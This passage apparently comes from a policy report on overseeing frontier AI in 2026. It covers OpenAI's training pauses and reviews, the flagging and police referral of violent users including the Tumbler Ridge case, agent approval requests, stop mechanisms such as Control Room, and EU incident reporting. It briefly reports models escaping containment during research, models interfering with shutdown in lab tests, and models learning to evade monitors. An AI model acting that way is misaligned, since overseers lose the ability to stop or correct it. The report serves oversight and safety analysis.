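Both pauses are evidence that a company's leaders will sometimes accept a commercial cost. OpenAI said the new security work alone meant "great cost and delays" for its research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the safety non-profit Fathom, who considered the first pause part of a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

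What OpenAI gave up was limited, though. Customers kept their products throughout the second pause, and Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical. Nobody yet knows whether the company would withdraw a profitable model or stop for a year. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was that it be "confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to decide when it was confident enough. It also expected to pause again.

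### Reviews before wider use

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called this an aspiration because new abilities can emerge as models improve and make a rigorous argument harder.

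By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It now requires one review before staff can use a model and another before its public release. During research, models train without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI also has a central system for stopping a job.

These reviews usefully supplement tiers because they depend on who is about to use the model. A model must pass one even if it has reached no new tier, so it is less likely to go unexamined because of a mistake in measuring its capabilities. But a review before staff use comes too late to prevent an escape during research, which is when both the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape began. For that stage, OpenAI depends on containment, monitoring and the proposed documentation for each training run. The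 documentation would help most if managers had to approve it before the run began, when they would lose the least by stopping.

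## How warning signs in use reach a person

A company's review of a model before release misses many signs of danger because they appear only when people use it. Users have more conversations with the model than any staff could read, so software has to choose which conversations a person sees. With AI agents, a warning can also reach a person when the agent stops before a risky step and asks its user for permission.

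### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes every step by which warning signs of violence in ChatGPT reach a person. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known forbidden material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that people can also report content to the company.

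A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The context matters because a crime novelist and someone planning an attack can write almost the same sentence. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, act against the account or pass the case on for closer review.

Penalties range from a warning to a ban, depending partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

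Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the overall risk against structured criteria. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. In its post, OpenAI doesn't list the criteria or say who makes the final decision.

Some responses don't require an employee. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that under changes announced in October, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

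Organised misuse needs a different kind of investigation, because each message may look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a case that began with some AI-generated social media posts. A reviewer who saw only one of them would have had little reason to act, but investigators followed the posts to a supposed expert community based in Israel, with a website of copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. OpenAI banned the whole group of accounts.

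### How many flags people can read

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. An automated check catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it flags 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the day's flags take about 840 hours to review, or 105 people reading for eight hours without a break. Covering all seven days with staff who work five days a week would take about 147 people.

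The developer can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the score at which the check flags a conversation. The table compares the original threshold with a stricter one, which requires stronger evidence to flag a conversation, and a looser one. The error rates are invented, but with any check the developer has to choose between more false alarms and more missed cases.

| Threshold | Dangerous conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers needed |
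|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 11 |
| Original (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |
| Looser (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,043 |

The stricter setting needs 94 fewer reviewers but misses 20 dangerous conversations a day instead of 5. The looser setting misses only 1 but needs a thousand reviewers, who would read about 1,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The table does not account for reviewers probably becoming worse at spotting dangerous conversations when almost everything they see is a false alarm.

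As the setting is loosened, the number of harmless conversations exposed grows faster than the number of dangerous ones caught. Moving from the stricter setting to the original one catches 15 more dangerous conversations and exposes about 9,000 more harmless ones to a stranger, or 600 for each extra catch. Moving to the looser setting catches 4 more and exposes another 90,000, or 22,500 for each extra catch. Many of those conversations would be about fear, anger or abuse, because a check for violence flags that kind of language. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, which makes each reading less harmful, but reviewers still read just as many conversations.

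Adding a second automated check often works better than changing the threshold. Suppose a slower, more capable model rereads all 10,100 flags with more context, keeps 95% of the real ones and discards 90% of the false ones. People would then receive about 1,090 flags, of which 90 are real. That is almost the same workload as under the stricter setting, but it catches 10 more dangerous conversations. The second check helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. It also still involves a model reading everyone's flagged messages.

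Judging whole accounts instead of single conversations also helps, as with the thirty virus questions asked over two weeks. In the best-known case where this chain failed, the attacker had repeatedly set off OpenAI's automated checks.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five students at a local school, and then herself. The Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but did so only after the shooting.

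*OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The Standard, citing the same *Journal* article, adds that some of the employees saw a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities. The leaders decided against it.

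The early steps of the chain therefore worked. Software found the account, people read the messages, and OpenAI closed the account. But OpenAI judged that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

That may have been a correct reading of the rule. The attack came eight months later, so in June 2025 it probably wasn't imminent in any ordinary sense. The problem lies more in the rule, which provided no good way to handle a user who seemed dangerous but had mentioned no date. A ban made this worse in one respect, because OpenAI could no longer monitor the account and the ban gave no one else a reason to watch the person.

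The attacker also opened a second account, which OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. But the police had already had contact with the attacker over mental health, so officers might have learned little from a report of violent writing, or they might have combined it with what they knew and acted. The chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI alongside the attacker's access to weapons and mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest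 into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

### The criticism and what OpenAI changed

Some of the criticism concerned OpenAI's behaviour after the attack. The company met provincial officials the next day, in a meeting arranged before the attack, and the province says OpenAI didn't mention the account, 1130 NewsRadio reports. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

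The family of a seriously injured girl has since sued OpenAI for negligence, and in September British Columbia was also suing the company in California, alleging that it failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The same month, *Mother Jones* published an account of the attacker's alleged conversations with ChatGPT, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the details shocked her. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine didn't describe its sources. If the account is accurate, both ChatGPT's answers and the referral process failed, and a lower threshold for calling the police would address only the second failure.

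OpenAI's most important change is that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet its threshold for referral. The threshold is still an imminent and credible risk. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports the first two as the company's response to the shooting.

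The timing of the new criteria matters because, if they took effect before February, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported the attacker but hadn't applied it to its old file on them. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the attack, dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and reported no answer. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new standards and report any that met them. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when asked.

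When a developer changes its criteria for reporting users, it would be worth rereading the most serious cases it once judged too ambiguous to report. The developer already has, in effect, a list of these people, so rereading their cases takes far less work than scanning new conversations. But older messages are weaker evidence of what someone intends now, so the developer would need to avoid sending the police a large batch of outdated reports.

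### How readily should a company call the police?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. This number is hard to interpret because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges.

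One case OpenAI cites involves a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. That means he was detained around 20 June, so the referral apparently came before the quarter whose total the case is meant to illustrate.

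If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the man denies guilt through his lawyer, who also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. This matters whatever the facts of the case, because a violent message means something different if the model prompted it as part of a story. A company that reports someone should hand over both sides of the conversation, as far as the law allows.

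The earlier arithmetic also applies to referrals. Suppose reviewers of the 10,100 flags recognise 90% of the real cases and mistake 1% of the harmless ones for real. They would pass on about 86 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones. If the company reported all of them, more than half of the people visited by police would have done nothing but write something alarming. This is a good reason for the extra investigation that OpenAI carries out before a referral.

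OpenAI has itself said that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical article by the law firm Edelson. Distress is a small harm compared with a shooting, but the comparison should include how many people would suffer it for each attack prevented. Fear of being reported could also stop people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts when it might direct them to help.

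Still, the harm from a mistaken referral depends on how the police respond. A call to a local officer who knows the family is much less harmful than an armed visit. A direct contact point like the one OpenAI promised Canada could therefore make a lower referral threshold more acceptable, if the people who receive the reports are trained to assess them.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose. In the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. One involved a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

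OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats ended automatically. The most useful figures would be the number of flags, the number read by a person, the number that led to referrals, and the number of referrals that turned out to be mistaken. Without the number of mistaken referrals, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 referrals was too many or too few.

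### When the model stops and asks

Flags mostly concern users who may be dangerous. An agent can also do damage that its user never wanted, which the user is often best placed to prevent. Agents are therefore usually expected to ask the user before taking a step that is hard to undo or that has serious consequences for money, privacy or other people. Such steps include paying an invoice, emailing a client, deleting files and changing who can open an account. An agent can read a web page or draft a reply without asking, since the user can discard the result.

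The same action can fall on either side of this line. Deleting a folder, for example, is harmless if a backup exists and disastrous otherwise. An agent that has not checked for a backup should ask, but it must first recognise that the backup matters.

For an approval request to prevent harm, the agent has to recognise the risky step and the user has to read the request carefully. If an agent recognises 90% of risky steps, and its user reads 70% of the requests carefully enough to catch a mistake, together they stop 63% of the risky steps. If the developer then makes the agent more cautious, it might recognise 99% of risky steps but ask twenty times as often. If the user, worn down by the requests, now reads only 10% of them that carefully, together they stop about 10% of the risky steps.

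These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why safety can't be measured only by how often an agent asks for approval. A test of the agent alone would rank the second version above the first, even though the second protects its user far less. A better test would have real users work with the agent for several days, include some harmful requests among those it makes, and count how many the users refuse.

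Approving everything out of habit is an understandable response to a long run of harmless requests. People use agents to save time, and checking the hundredth file change takes nearly as long as checking the first. The developer can do more about this than the user can:

- ask less often, by letting the agent take reversible steps freely within a limited workspace;
- describe the consequence ("delete 4,000 photos with no backup") instead of showing a technical command;
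- set a spending limit in advance, so that the agent asks only when it would exceed the limit;
- delay an irreversible step for a few minutes, so that the user can still cancel it.

A developer can also have a second model approve routine steps and refer only doubtful ones to the user. The user then gets fewer requests, but the second model may miss dangerous steps for the same reasons that monitors miss other misbehaviour.

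Approval requests don't stop a user who wants the harm, because that user will say yes. A company therefore can't replace flagging with approval requests, even for agents. It also shouldn't rely only on training the agent to ask. If the software around the model blocks every payment until the user confirms it, the agent has to pause even when the model misjudges the step or tries to avoid oversight, as long as the model can't change that software.

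### What the rules require of this chain

The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, but leaves most of this chain to them. The European Commission text lists eight example safeguards, which include monitoring inputs and outputs but not asking a user for approval. Neither Measure 3.5 on monitoring nor Measure 5.1 on safeguards requires a person to read a flag, sets a time limit for doing so or specifies when to tell the police about a user. Measure 9.1 mentions the police as a source of information, requiring signatories to check police reports for serious incidents involving their models.

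Measure 8.3 is the most relevant to the dispute inside OpenAI. Under it, companies should promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions and by acting appropriately on internal reports. A company that let reviewers take a disagreement with its leaders to an independent person would fit that description well. But the measure concerns systemic risk, and the danger from one armed user would probably not count as systemic.

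California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Its duties concern catastrophic risks, meaning those involving more than 50 casualties. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). A developer could probably follow its safety framework fully without a policy on when to report a violent user.

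Canada is considering a more direct rule. Two weeks after the attack, two McGill University researchers argued in a memo to federal ministers that chatbots should immediately be brought under a new online harms law (Owen and Hayes, 2026, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*). In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, take emergency measures in crises, and publish reports on how they had met their duties (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The crisis protocols would cover self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

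The summary of Bill C-34 in the Parliament of Canada text includes the phrase "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations". On its own, that could mean showing a helpline number, sending the conversation to a reviewer or calling the police. The law firm Osler writes in *Bill C-34 at a glance* that key details will depend on later regulations. Osler also seems to read the bill as not requiring companies to search proactively for harmful content. If that is right, a company could have fewer crises to deal with if it did less to look for them.

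Stronger duties would create the opposite danger. An Epoch Times opinion article objects that the bill's unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would give companies every incentive to protect themselves, putting users' privacy at risk. The Department of Justice Canada's legal statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The regulations could reduce both dangers by defining when a company must refer a user to the police, and by protecting a company that reviewed a case properly and decided in good faith not to refer the user.

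## Whether a person can stop or take over a running model

A warning does little good if the person who receives it can't stop the model. EU law will require a way to interrupt certain AI systems, but the requirement won't cover general-purpose models as such. At least one developer, OpenAI, has built a system for halting its models anyway.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can override their output and interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. When stopped, the system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

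Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 14 is in the second. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

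Even then, the article will apply to general-purpose models only indirectly. If a recruitment firm builds one into a tool for screening applicants, the tool will need a stop button. Pressing it would stop the tool, but the model would keep running for other users.

Article 14 did not take effect on the day originally planned, but the AI Office gained the power that day to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says these rules address risks including "AI acting outside human control". The Code covers this risk under loss of control, which the European Commission text defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of risk and states that some risks can develop faster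 than safeguards can respond.

Yet no measure in the Code requires a stop mechanism, and none of the eight example safeguards in Measure 5.1 is one. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to withdraw or recall a model where necessary, but that is a decision about a product, which a company could take weeks to make. The measure doesn't ensure that an engineer can halt an agent that is deleting files.

A signatory must still keep the risk of losing control acceptable, and it's hard to see how it could justify releasing a highly autonomous model that it had no way to stop. But the Code doesn't specify how quickly the stop must work, which copies it must reach or who may use it. Developers will need to be able to stop their models however the models change over the next five years, so the usual argument for flexibility, that specific requirements soon go out of date, is weak here.

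Two voluntary frameworks are more explicit. Manage 2.4, an item in the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who know that using those mechanisms is their job. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical points. Neither framework sets a deadline for stopping a system or imposes penalties.

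Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and supports the bill, said in a statement that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down.

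### Approving, supervising and shutting down

"Human control" can mean several different arrangements. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records to a new database overnight.

An employee could approve each action before the agent takes it. But checking 2,000 actions at 20 seconds each would take about 11 hours, and the company might as well have done the work by hand. In practice, people approve only the riskier steps, or start approving steps without reading them.

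An employee could instead supervise the agent, watching a log or waiting for an alert while it works, and interrupt it if necessary. This takes much less time, but the agent may do some damage before anyone reacts.

The bluntest option is to shut the model down, either for one job or for every user. An engineer can do this knowing only that something has gone wrong. But if the model was moving records to a new database, the company may be left with 23,000 records there and 17,000 still in the old one.

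Taking over is harder than any of these because someone has to finish the job. That person must work out which records have moved and know both databases well enough to continue. A company that has relied on the agent for two years may no longer employ anyone who knows them that well.

Approval also works less well the longer a model runs. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that many controls were designed to block single actions or send them to the user for approval, and that this is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours, days or even weeks. For example, exporting a customer list and opening a connection to an outside server are each routine, but a person who approved them three hours apart might never notice that together they amount to a leak.

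### Why human control should make a system safe

Rules that require human control rarely spell out how it prevents harm. The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. A person learns of the danger before the harm is done.
2. The person understands what the model is doing well enough to judge it.
3. The person has the authority to intervene and is willing to use it.
4. The model stops when the person gives the order.

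If all four premises are true, it follows that the person prevents the harm, but a stop button helps only with the last premise.

### Getting the alert in time

The person has to receive the alert, understand it, decide what to do, and halt the model before the harm occurs. OpenAI has published enough figures to estimate how long this takes for its research models.

In August 2026, OpenAI described monitoring in several stages. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. The halting system that OpenAI announced in November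 can add up to 35 seconds.

If every stage takes as long as OpenAI allows, an hour and 35 seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the halt. An agent that acts every five seconds would take more than 700 actions in that time. Most halts should come sooner, since these are upper limits, and OpenAI may have tightened them since August.

The 35 seconds make up about 1% of that hour. Eliminating them would hardly matter when a person has to decide whether to halt the model, but would matter much more when software can trigger the halt automatically, because those seconds could then be most of the total time.

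These times all start when monitoring detects something, so a fast halt does not help with behaviour that goes undetected. UK AISI found that more capable models are becoming harder to monitor, which is also a reason to doubt that people will be alerted in time.

### Understanding what the model is doing

The evidence against the second premise is the strongest. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used in courts and welfare offices. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with research on how people actually use algorithmic advice and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect.

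A later experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

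The radiologists were trained people doing a familiar task with the evidence in front of them. Someone who supervises an agent often has less evidence, perhaps a summary that the agent wrote about its own work. However, the radiologists were looking for disease and had no particular reason to suspect the software. A supervisor whose only task is to catch an agent's mistakes might do better.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This is discouraging for oversight of the most capable models, which now outperform their supervisors at many tasks.

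But the experiments mostly measured how often the final answer was right, while a supervisor's purpose is to prevent disasters. Someone who wrongly overrides ten good decisions and prevents one disaster would score badly on that measure but may still be well worth employing. The results are therefore stronger evidence against having a person second-guess every output than against having one intervene only in emergencies.

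Article 14 addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but awareness probably won't reduce it much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. Changing the overseer's task seems more promising. The developer could show the overseer the evidence before the model's explanation, or have the overseer predict the model's next step and investigate only when the model does something else.

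Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to public bodies. Before adopting an algorithm, they would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. If the same rule applied to general-purpose models, a developer couldn't count human supervision as a safeguard until it had tested supervisors on realistic failures. The Code doesn't clearly require such a test, though a signatory that relied heavily on human supervision would have trouble justifying its Model Report without one.

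### Authority and willingness to act

Companies can more easily make the third premise true, because they decide who has authority. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 is in the third of the postponed sections, so it too will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

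A human overseer who lacks the authority to intervene can make matters worse. Green warns that oversight policies let software vendors and public bodies avoid responsibility by blaming the official who was supposed to catch the error. An employee who watches a log all night but needs a sleeping manager's permission to stop the agent is in much the same position, because the employee can be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

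People who are able to stop a model may still be unwilling to. Stopping it has immediate, visible downsides, while the harm this prevents is uncertain and, if the stop works, never happens. OpenAI's rule for critical alarms sensibly makes a pause the default, so nobody has to be certain of the danger before acting.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government authority to order a shutdown and would use fines to get companies to comply. Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so even the larger fine might not be enough by itself to make it comply. But defying a national security order would have other consequences, and a company would probably comply to avoid them.

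Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, with no details of the security concern. Anthropic disagreed with the order but announced the same day that it would comply.

### Whether the stop works

The same episode is good evidence for the fourth premise, at least for models that run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic could cut off two models while leaving its others running, but it could not limit the cut-off to the foreign nationals the order concerned.

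OpenAI has published more about how its mechanism works. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including those in which models train, take tests or process data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
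2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks it as ended.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It doesn't, so the software refuses and the model produces nothing further.

The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one again. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate.

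In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop mechanism shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI's design meets this condition fairly well because software outside the model refuses the requests. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, this software refuses all requests until the service returns, so a model that disabled Control Room would stop itself. However, an ordinary fault in Control Room could halt every research job that depends on it.

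The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research, but it doesn't run ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services are more centralised in design and already have procedures for emergencies and for taking a model offline. The report gives no stopping time for these services, although far more people use them.

Control Room also works by withholding the model's next output. Based on this description, a program the model had already started might keep running until someone ended it separately, so an engineer who halts an agent should check what it has left behind.

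### What stopping cannot undo

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo what it has already done. If the agent has sent 300 emails, paid an invoice or published a password, the company must deal with each separately. Developers can prepare by giving agents reversible versions of common actions, such as moving files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them, and by keeping a log that the agent can't edit. The log also makes it easier for a person to take over, because they can see where the agent stopped.

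The phrase "safe state" in Article 14 matters because stopping instantly isn't always safe. The company with half its records in each database would be better off if the agent finished the record it was on, locked both databases and then stopped. If a model can do thousands of tasks, its developer can't define a safe state for each one in advance. The business that gives the agent its task can usually do this better, which may be a reason for the Act to apply this duty to high-risk systems and not to models.

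Copies are harder to stop because a developer can't halt a model running on someone else's computer. For downloadable models, the fourth premise is therefore false from the day of release. It could also become false for a model kept on the developer's servers if a thief copied its parameters or the model copied them out itself. The European Commission text counts this kind of escape among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and the Code's security commitment requires signatories to protect against it. So although the Code doesn't mention stop mechanisms, this commitment helps keep models stoppable.

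Stopping a model can also harm people who depend on it. Anthropic's customers lost two models in one evening. A software company could switch to another model with some inconvenience, but a hospital that used one to sort urgent cases would need a plan for losing it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of November 2026 by the European Commission's advisers on science and ethics, describes growing dependence on AI in public services, critical infrastructure and crisis management. It recommends stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are hard to reverse. Dependence can itself make a use hard to reverse, even if each of the model's actions is easy to undo, because the people in charge may hesitate to stop a service that a city relies on.

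Measures milder than shutdown help here. The kill switch bill mentions throttling before it mentions shutdown. A developer could also remove a model's tools but still let it answer questions, or move its users to an older model.

### Cut-offs that need no person

If people are often too slow and too trusting, it makes sense to let software stop the model. US stock exchanges similarly pause trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, except near the close, and nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified. Software can react within seconds, at any hour, without the fear of upsetting a senior colleague that might make a person hesitate.

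OpenAI has already adopted this approach for some dangers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if the monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This is a good trigger because the models are supposed to have no connection. Almost any contact therefore means that something has failed, and nobody needs to interpret the model's intentions.

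Most triggers are less clear. If a developer runs 50,000 research jobs a day and its monitor wrongly stops 0.2% of them, there are 100 false halts a day. If each wastes half an hour, the developer loses 50 hours of work spread over thousands of machines, which is tolerable. A single false halt of a public model could interrupt millions of people at once, some of them doing something important. The case for automatic cut-offs is therefore much stronger for research jobs and single accounts than for whole services.

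An attacker who learned which behaviour triggers a cut-off could also provoke false halts to take a competitor's service offline. During training, if a developer penalises the runs that its monitor stops, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Staff who know that the monitor will catch the serious cases may also pay less attention to the rest, which is another example of automation bias.

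These objections are good reasons to limit what an automatic cut-off may stop, but they don't justify waiting for a person when a research model has broken out of its environment. Someone still has to choose the triggers beforehand and decide afterwards whether the model may continue. The second decision makes better use of a person's judgement because the model is no longer acting. The reviewer can take a day to read the logs and ask for help, while a supervisor watching the model live might have only seconds. A developer would lose that advantage if its software restarted jobs automatically after a fixed time.

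## Reporting incidents to public authorities

When a developer halts a model that has done harm, people outside the company may never find out. A government can restrict the model, question the developer or warn other possible victims only if it knows what happened, so state intervention usually depends on a report. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three American state laws came later.

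### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Commitment 9 of the Code specifies the deadline in days.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
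| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the incident. The developer can't wait for proof that the model caused the harm, because reasonable suspicion is enough. The European Commission text allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them.

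A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a breach. This is probably because a breach or a power failure can spread, and officials who hear of it early may still be able to contain it.

In the first report, the developer gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. Later reports add related patterns from monitoring and a root cause analysis, which covers the model's harmful outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The developer must record any information that is still missing.

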